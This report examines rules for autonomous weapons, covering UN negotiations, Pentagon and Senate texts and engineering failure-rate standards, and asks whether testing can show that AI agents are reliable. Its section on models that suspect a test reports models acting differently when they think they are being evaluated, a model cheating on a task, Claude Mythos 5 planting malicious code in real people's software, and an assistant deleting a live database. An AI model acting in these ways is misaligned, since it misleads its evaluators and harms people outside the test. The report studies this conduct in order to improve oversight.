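The text changed several times that week. A revised draft dropped a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Cuba objected, saying that most of those present had supported the paragraph, and Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three terms, according to a United Nations transcript from the day before adoption.

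The group also settled that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put this reading on record (United Nations transcript of the final day). A Patriot battery might therefore meet the definition even while its crew keeps it in a manual mode. The chair also distinguished a group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the machine chooses. An officer who authorises attacks on "tanks", rather than on one particular tank column, has left the selection to the weapon.

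States adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch summarised one of its requirements, which is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Austria said that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations. Both statements are in the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

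The adopted text is not law, and Turkey joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations. Turkey also stated for the record that the limit on changing missions still allows a machine to act by itself within parameters a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". This could be a large exception, depending on what a weapon is allowed to do to protect itself.

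### The dispute over predictability

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four terms, predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The draft calls for people to decide, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would be lawful. They can do this only if the weapon is predictable, and their decision means little unless it reliably behaves as they anticipated. The draft also requires accountability and investigations, and Pakistan argued that neither is possible after the weapon is used without traceability and explainability.

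This argument is strong in the drone's case, because a commander can't weigh the danger to a clinic against the value of destroying a radar without knowing which radar the drone will hit. A commander who approved the mission would still be making a human decision, but would be basing it on the average danger and value across the radars the drone might hit.

Earlier in the same debate, Russia had objected that it was unclear what the terms meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define them but said that accepting them undefined would be a problem. The United Arab Emirates considered predictability and reliability very important, but agreed that the group had no settled technical or legal definitions.

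Two states could accept the same sentence containing the word "traceable" and build quite different recording equipment, because the word is understood in different ways. Some delegates took it to mean that investigators could trace an attack back to a responsible person. Britain said that engineers generally use it for reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, which is close to explainability, and suggested keeping only "explainability" (United Nations transcript).

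Russia's objection is fair, but it doesn't justify leaving the terms out. The laws of war already depend on words without exact definitions, such as "excessive" harm to civilians and "feasible" precautions, and armies have developed their meaning through practice. Defining the terms might not have changed Russia's position, because it told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control.

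Other governments accepted the idea but worried about its strictness. After the chair removed the word "adequately" before "predictable and reliable", Turkey warned that a literal reader could demand a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, including one operated by people. Australia suggested a more useful standard, that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its use lawful. This partly answers Russia because it defines the terms by their purpose, but it leaves each state to decide how predictable and explainable a system must be.

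The United States objected on different, legal grounds, saying that the laws of war contain no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It argued that any such requirement should therefore refer to the existing rules on attacks, which oblige commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. It also opposed the prohibition on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit, calling it unclear and a duplicate of existing law. It proposed that states "should, as appropriate" test these weapons to assess their reliability, the only one of the four terms it kept.

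The practical difference is smaller than the dispute suggests, because a commander who must take precautions already has to know something about what the weapon will do. But a separate requirement would oblige a ministry to show that its officers can understand a weapon before they take it to war, whereas a rule on attacks mostly applies once someone plans an attack.

In August, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross committee, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a treaty that would go further than any version of the draft. It would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force (Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026)). The committee thought the August draft captured much of what states agreed on, but wanted any binding agreement to include more (ICRC (2026)).

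### What the November conference decided

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

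The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished (Jurist). It did not authorise treaty negotiations. The Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward, while the Red Cross committee regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

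The delay matters because rules are easier to agree on before armed forces depend on a weapon. The Red Cross committee points out that the same convention banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread (ICRC). It is too late to do this for some of the weapons the definition covers, since automatic air defences have been in service for decades. Some observers want states to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. The main producers of these weapons would probably not join such a treaty, at least at first.

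### Directive 3000.09

For now, what armed forces may build depends more on national rules than on the UN text. The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Under the 2023 version, which the president has ordered the Pentagon to update, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. American officials have long argued that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and the task. A captain who carefully chooses the conditions for an Auto-Special rule on an Aegis ship might satisfy the directive without seeing any individual target. The phrase lacks a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association notes, so violations are hard to prove.

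The directive is more specific about design. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. The UN draft includes limits on time and area among its own. Developers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, but the directive sets no maximum probability.

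Senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

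Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, though they must still meet the directive's other requirements. The exemptions include human-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or overwhelming attacks. This covers the usual defensive roles of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, so the types of system behind the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024 can avoid the most demanding check. There is a case for the exemption, since these weapons are familiar and defend people who may have only seconds to react, but they also operate among friendly and civilian aircraft.

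### The Senate's 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of this into law in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The committee also urges the Pentagon there to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it wants to regulate autonomous weapons without discouraging them.

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specifically. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop its action, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and record its target selection data and logic.

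The last requirement resembles traceability and partly resembles explainability. Three months after a Senate committee endorsed something similar for American weapons, the US delegation in Geneva had serious concerns about the UN paragraph containing those terms. A government can consistently accept a rule at home that it doesn't want in an international text, but the committee evidently thought the idea was clear enough to write into law.

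The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could fill part of the gap in the record of air defence accidents, though the public would benefit less if it were secret.

The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work as expected against enemies who adapt, and that they are robust enough "to minimize failures". The administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress approved both the requirement and the cut, the office would have to do more checks with far fewer people.

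The draft would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. It is therefore narrower than the 2022 American commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions that inform the president's decision.

The committee draft is not binding until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, which apparently had not happened by the end of November. The draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and a Pentagon memo of 30 November still allowed for Congress not acting on that proposal.

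### Where the rules set numbers

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion for each hour of flight. At that rate, any one such failure could be expected about once a century in a fleet that flies ten million hours a year. Regulators also require that no single fault, however unlikely, be able to cause such a failure.

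The number comes from a simple calculation. Earlier airliners had a serious accident about once in every million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all such failures together could occur once in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance among them:

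10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The figure is a convention based on old accident rates and a round number, but it gives engineers a definite target and lets regulators reject a design that misses it. Nobody has a good way to calculate a failure probability for software, so regulators instead ask for stricter methods of development and checking as the possible harm increases.

The target also depends on how the manufacturer classifies a failure. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, partly because it optimistically assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, as the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019. The strictest target therefore didn't apply.

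Factories, railways and chemical plants use a more general standard, IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that protect people. It sets four "safety integrity levels". Each has one range for equipment that acts only in an emergency and another for equipment in frequent or constant use:

| Level | Chance that an emergency system fails when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for a system in constant use |
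|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers choose the level by comparing the danger without protection with the danger they will accept. Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach bursting point once in ten years, and the owner will accept a burst once in 20,000 years. An automatic valve must then cut the risk 2,000-fold, so it may fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which corresponds to level 3.

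As in aviation, the numbers apply mainly to hardware that wears out or breaks at random. The standard addresses design mistakes, including those in software, by prescribing methods of work. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above. An AI agent that chooses its own actions would fit the standard poorly, because its most dangerous mistakes are unlikely to come from broken hardware.

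### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is closer to the weapons texts than to these engineering standards. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or choose job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that the people supervising them can understand their abilities and limits, watch for problems, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them in a safe state.

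The article sets no failure rate and no minimum time for a person to intervene. It sets a number only for systems that identify people from a distance by their face or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Since both see the same answer from the machine, this protects people only if the second person checks the match afresh. A separate article requires makers to declare a system's accuracy but also sets no minimum.

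These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as tools that sort job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so its rule on human oversight will not apply to a military tool that suggests bombing targets.

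### Why the weapons texts set no failure rate

The UN draft, the Pentagon's directive and the Senate committee's text all call for some form of reliable or robust performance, but none sets a maximum failure rate. Delegates in Geneva argued over the words "adequately" and "sufficiently", and neither camp pressed for a figure.

Their reasons were different. Turkey's argument against absolute predictability does not apply to a limit such as one failure in 10,000, which allows some failures. The American position is harder to reconcile with a numerical limit, because it ties every requirement to the rules on attacks. Under those rules, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and what counts as excessive changes with each target. Russia wanted to let states choose their own methods of control, presumably including any numerical limits.

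States that supported stricter rules wanted to protect human judgement, which a permitted failure rate could undermine. A government might argue that a weapon meeting that limit no longer needed supervision. A published rate could also look like permission to kill a certain number of civilians by mistake. Many of these states saw the text as a starting point and expected to settle details in later negotiations.

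A failure rate is also harder to define for a weapon than for an aircraft part, which either fails or doesn't and whose flight hours are easy to count. Negotiators would first have to agree on what to count. The radar-hunting drone that explodes beside a clinic has worked as designed, so its failure rate would not include the strike. A rate per engagement would differ from a rate per friendly aircraft within range, as Patriot's record in 2003 showed. Measuring either rate would be difficult too, because enemies try to cause failures and states keep their weapons' performance secret.

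Weapons law can still set numerical limits, and the same convention's protocol on mines, revised in 1996, already does. No more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. States could agree on these limits because they cover one simple function that engineers can test without facing an enemy or judging proportionality.

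Negotiators could treat parts of an autonomous weapon in the same way, by setting a maximum rate at which it may fail to deactivate itself or may leave its assigned area. For the imaginary drone, a limit of one boundary crossing per 10,000 flights would protect the clinic better than a promise that the drone is "adequately predictable", provided that the commander had drawn the boundary in the right place. It is much harder to set a single limit on how often the drone confuses a radar with something that resembles one, because that error rate depends on what else is in the area.

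## Can testing show that an AI agent is predictable and reliable enough?

A limit such as one failure in 10,000 is useful only if someone can check that a machine meets it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in its performance. A commander whose submarine is out of radio contact has only indirect control, so the evidence from testing has to be good. For simple equipment, a short formula gives the number of tests needed, but AI agents often violate its assumptions.

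### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a machine fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an adverse event has not occurred in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They credit it to Hanley and recommend it for more than 30 cases. At the time, some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

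| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours |

Testing software against the aviation target would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running day and night would need 34 years, so nobody can show by testing alone that software meets the target. Shorter tests can also mislead. A machine that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has about a 74% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If a system fails once in 3,000 trials instead of passing them all, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

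The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester who runs 30 scenarios 100 times each has 3,000 results. But if failure depends mainly on the scenario, those results provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which, with no failures, give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. An enemy makes this worse by looking for scenarios the testers left out.

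The Pentagon's Maven system was used in conditions unlike those of its trials. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* reports that Maven's image-recognition software was at first trained only on Middle Eastern data, mainly from Afghanistan. When American forces used it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. The software had no bug, but a good test record from Afghanistan, though accurate for Afghanistan, would not have shown how well it would work in Ukraine.

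### Rare targets and false alarms

Tests can also mislead when their mix of cases differs from real use. Suppose that one radar track in 10,000 is hostile, and that a system detects 99% of hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million tracks, 100 are hostile, and the system detects 99 of them. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,900, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

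Now suppose testers used equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks so that they had plenty of hostile cases. In that test, 99.9% of the alarms would be real. The detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both settings, but an officer who had seen only the test would trust the alarms far too much.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real in use. To support that claim by the 3/n rule, testers would need about 30,000 harmless tracks without a false alarm. The tracks would have to include the airliners, damaged transponders and unusual flight paths that a crew might meet.

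### What ordinary testing assumes

The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined what could support such a promise. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the American and British militaries and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. For each practice, they identified the underlying assumptions about the system being tested.

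Their framework is the assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument that links the two. For example, a claim might be that an agent identifies ships correctly, and the evidence might be 3,000 exercises. The argument has to explain why those exercises are a good guide to what the agent will do at sea. Richard and colleagues conclude that this argument is the weak part for AI agents, because agents undermine eight assumptions that it usually depends on:

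| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | The agent works out new sequences of actions as it runs |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses its sources, and text it retrieves can act as an instruction |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases stay the same | Tools and other agents can join after certification |
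| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without any new software |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as circumstances change |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Each agent's input is whatever another agent has just written |
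| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Agents change, delegate and speed up the work |

Some of these assumptions were already weak for older systems. Testers could not try every flight path against Patriot, and its operators could not always stop it in time. The assumptions are much weaker for AI agents, because engineers could at least read Patriot's rules and see which situations they covered.

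Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from the properties of agents and from published descriptions of test methods, without testing any agents. Armed forces may have better methods in classified programmes, and testers often rely on know-how that official documents leave out. The study is therefore good evidence of gaps in the public methods, but weaker evidence that any particular system is unsafe.

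### Moving the wrong unit

In one scenario, an agent tracks the readiness of units across a theatre of war and proposes new assignments to the commander. One proposal would move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. Another would remove the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before the attack begins, and leave that force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

Testers commonly save effort by grouping cases that should produce the same kind of behaviour and testing one case from each group. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester could put them in the same group, test only the maintenance unit and record a pass. Testing every possible reassignment is impractical, because 40 units, ten tasks and 24 possible starting hours give 9,600 single reassignments and about 46 million pairs of them.

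The testers could instead sort reassignments by their consequences, such as whether the unit protects another and how soon a battle will start. This would catch the dangerous proposal, but someone would have to know in advance which consequences matter. Someone would also have to decide what the commander has authorised. Richard and colleagues warn that the agent will otherwise use whatever authority its tools allow.

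### Three good plans that don't fit together

In another scenario, a planning agent receives a campaign objective and divides the work among three other agents, which handle supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns a plan that is sound by itself, but the plans may assume different positions and dates for the same forces. The strike plan might need aircraft to fly on day three from a base that, under the supply plan, gets no fuel until day four. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this conflict.

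Human staffs often catch such conflicts while talking to each other. The coordinating agent replaces those conversations, so the checks they provided are lost. Two staffs may also give the system the same problem and get different plans, even though neither has made a mistake. Testers therefore have to run the same problem many times and measure how widely the plans vary.

Testing agents separately can also miss security problems. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker succeeded 43% of the time by combining two language models, each of which produced unsafe output less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment shows that low failure rates for the parts do not guarantee a low rate for the combination, although it tested deliberate misuse of two models rather than a command system.

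Agents built on the same underlying model can also make the same mistakes, a problem known as common-cause failure. If a strike agent and the agent that checks its work both misread the same kind of image, the check adds little protection. Buying models from different suppliers reduces this risk, though the suppliers may train on similar data.

Testing the whole group of agents directly takes many trials. If each agent can be in ten relevant conditions, three agents have 1,000 combinations and six have a million. Results also vary so much between runs that improvements are hard to detect. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

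### Small errors over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task. If each step succeeds with probability s, and any failure ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps correctly is sⁿ:

| Each step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time but the agent fixes nine mistakes in ten, it does as well as one with a 0.1% error rate. The calculation can be too optimistic if testers measured each step from a clean start. An early mistake may do no harm by itself but leave the agent with a false picture of the situation, which makes later steps more likely to fail.

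Testers therefore need to run whole tasks, and each run counts as only one trial. They also need to look at how the agent got its result. An agent may produce an acceptable plan after deleting a file or querying a system it had no permission to use, and a test that grades only the plan would count this as a success.

Average success rates also don't show whether a commander can predict when an agent will fail. Suppose two agents each succeed at 80% of their work. One always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and fails at the other two. The other has an 80% chance of success at every task. A commander can learn to keep the first agent away from the two tasks it can't do, but can't tell when the second agent will fail.

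Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this as consistency. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and average over tasks. The agent that always fails at the same two tasks scores 1, and the one with an 80% chance at everything scores 0.36. They treat predictability separately and define it more narrowly than the weapons negotiators do, as whether an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success.

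A February 2026 study tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that large recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Consistency and predictability needed the most work. Newer models may do better, and the study did not cover deliberate attacks, but it still gives good reason not to infer reliability from a rising benchmark score.

Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare disaster. They cite real failures such as Replit's coding assistant deleting a live database despite instructions not to.

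### When test evidence goes out of date

Engineers normally retest a system when someone changes it, which works if its behaviour changes only when its software does. But an AI agent with memory can behave differently after six weeks of work, even though the files in its certified version are unchanged. Suppose the agent that maintains a naval task group's shared picture wrongly concludes in week two that a certain radar is unreliable. In week six it may still ignore that radar, although it never did so in testing.

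If testers ran 3,000 trials without a failure before the agent entered service, their result applies to an agent whose memory is empty or holds whatever they gave it. Freezing the memory would keep the evidence valid, but the agent could then no longer pass an up-to-date picture from one watch to the next, which is the reason for using it. Wiping the memory regularly would limit how far the agent can drift, but would lose useful information each time.

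A better option is to copy the agent with its current memory and test the copy. Testers can change one remembered item at a time to see which items affect its decisions, a method that Richard and colleagues call state fuzzing. This works best if the system recorded each item's source when storing it, which few systems do. Correcting a false item is difficult because the agent may already have used it in summaries, plans and messages to other agents.

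### Models that suspect a test

The 3/n rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That may not hold for an AI model, which, unlike a valve, can sometimes tell the two apart. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that tests stay informative only if their designers account for the possibility that a system understands its situation and reasons strategically about it.

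Models now often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI, the British government institute that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Models may not mention these suspicions. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK AISI found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

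Test results are still useful if a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Evidence so far suggests that some models behave differently when they suspect a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they strengthened it.

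*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which models were given a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when an added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

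Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks when it believes it is in a test and once in 100 when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of about 1 in 360. If it recognises 96%, they will measure about 1 in 735. In real use, the rate is still 1 in 100, as long as the agent does not mistake real use for a test. Running more trials would not correct the testers' estimate, but it would make them more confident in it.

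Mistaking real use for a test can be dangerous too. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the same British institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people unconnected to the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. This advice is sensible for command systems, because exercises and real operations can look alike on a screen.

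Developers could help by reporting how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings so they can detect unexpressed suspicion and alter it to see how behaviour changes.

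### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that public test methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as the methods mature:

| Group | Claims that testing might support |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent is trustworthy in one defined role and setting. Testers can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even if the final answer looks right. Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they happen. |
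| Stability | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. They can trace the change to its source and judge whether it was justified. An authorised correction reaches everything that depended on the old information, in time to matter. |
| Composability | Testers have tested the agents together and can explain any differences from the separate tests. They can observe and test the messages between agents. They can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread. They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. |

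The table has no claims about supervisability. Richard and colleagues left it for later research because studying it requires experiments on people, and because they would have to measure how well an agent performs before they could judge whether an officer trusts it too much. There is therefore less test evidence for the promise of human oversight than for the promise of rigorous testing.

Testing the narrower claims also requires good tools. Testers often use another language model as a judge to check thousands of long runs for unsafe steps. In the first comparison of such judges against expert ratings, none did well on every type of task. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using these judges to select runs for closer review, but not to certify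 a system.

### Which remedies have people tried?

Several proposals accept that testing before use will leave gaps. Most have a record in other fields, but much less of one for AI agents in command:

| Remedy | Where people already use something similar | For AI agents in command |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mission limits | Driverless cars, which operate only on certain roads and in certain conditions | Proposal |
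| Runtime constraints | Trading limits and automated checks on coding agents | Proposal, with early research on other agents |
| Staged fielding | Driverless cars, which companies test with specialists behind the wheel | Proposal |
| Continuous monitoring | AI models that review other agents' actions | Early research; not validated for command |
| Approvals that expire | Related rules in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices | Proposal |
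| Certification before purchase | Airliners, which regulators must approve | Proposal |

The last column reflects public information, so secret programmes may have gone further.

#### Mission limits and runtime constraints

Narrow limits make testing easier because testers have fewer situations to sample. A driverless-car company can list road types, speeds and weather, then test across that list. A commander could similarly restrict the allocation agent to supply and maintenance units in one region. But a battle is harder to describe in advance than a road, and an enemy may try to push the agent outside its limits.

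A runtime constraint is a rule enforced by separate software before the agent acts. For example, a rule could block any reassignment of a screening unit within six hours of an attack unless the commander approves. Testers can examine this rule much more thoroughly than they can examine the agent, because the rule has no memory and few inputs. If the agent proposes such a move once in 1,000 tasks and the check misses one in 1,000 of those moves, a forbidden move gets through about once in a million tasks, provided the two failures are independent.

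Constraints protect only against dangers that someone has written down. Software can check a rule like "do not move this unit", but "protect the main force" is too vague to check. Constraints can therefore support strong claims about particular actions, but the quality of the agent's other decisions remains uncertain.

#### Staged fielding and expiring approvals

In staged fielding, an organisation gives an agent more freedom as evidence builds up. The allocation agent could first make recommendations that nobody acts on, then take part in exercises, then advise on supply units, and only later on combat units. Each stage provides trials closer to real use than those before.

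Under the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 trials without a failure. At that rate, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure in the next 300 uses. A commander might accept that risk for a supply recommendation that an officer can reverse the next day, but not for an action that could kill friendly troops. Staged fielding can therefore safely produce evidence about mistakes that people can notice and undo, but not about disasters.

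An organisation can deal with ageing evidence by making approvals expire. Suppose the agent makes 100 recommendations a day and its approval lasts 30 days. If staff check all 3,000 recommendations and find no failure, they can renew the approval with fresh evidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000. Staff have to examine each recommendation properly, because an error that an officer approves out of routine would count as a success. The approval should also lapse early if the organisation changes the model, adds a tool or brings in another agent.

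Richard and colleagues want each approval to have an expiry condition and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much a system's behaviour should change before its owner retests or withdraws it. A practical objection is that an approval might expire in the middle of a battle, and commanders would then be tempted to extend it without new evidence unless their staff could still do the work themselves. American medical regulators offer a partial model by letting manufacturers get advance approval for a limited range of later changes.

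#### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring can show that an agent has changed, but waiting for failures is slow. If the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, an observer needs about 600 uses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Researchers therefore also track ordinary behaviour, such as which tools an agent uses and in what order, because every run provides information about it. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, a monitor that tracked ordinary behaviour detected changes faster than fixed alarm thresholds did.

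A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline, because each day looks much like the day before. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the certified agent and regularly give both versions the same live inputs. Differences in their outputs show how far the agent in service has changed since testing, although some changes may be improvements.

Organisations also commonly use a language model to review another agent's actions and written reasoning, and to block harmful actions. This depends on the reasoning being informative. In pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitoring is still useful, but a safety case that depends on it needs retesting with each new model.

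#### Certification before purchase

ARI wants Congress to require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, human oversight, explainability and other properties before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing gaps in its training data, known failures, the conditions it was tested in and the uses it is not certified for. With such a document, commanders could have known in advance that Maven was trained on data from a region unlike Ukraine.

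The case for certifying early is that a buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. After that, changing the model's training data is expensive, and units start to depend on the system. But certification takes time that developers and armed forces are reluctant to give. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get far less time with new models before release. A certificate also can't cover memories the agent has yet to form or tools that staff have yet to connect, so the Pentagon would need to give it an expiry date.

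## Can an organisation be built that avoids catastrophic failure?

Testing can't find all of a machine's faults, so the people who use it have to catch the remaining faults before these cause serious harm. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that, for some technologies, no organisation can do this indefinitely. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered him by studying organisations that seemed to be doing so.

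### Perrow's argument

The stuck valve at Three Mile Island was one of several small faults that combined. The accident began when a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, shutting off two cooling pumps. Backup pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed in their pipework, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. The relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All of this took 13 seconds, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 report for the Washington think tank CNAS.

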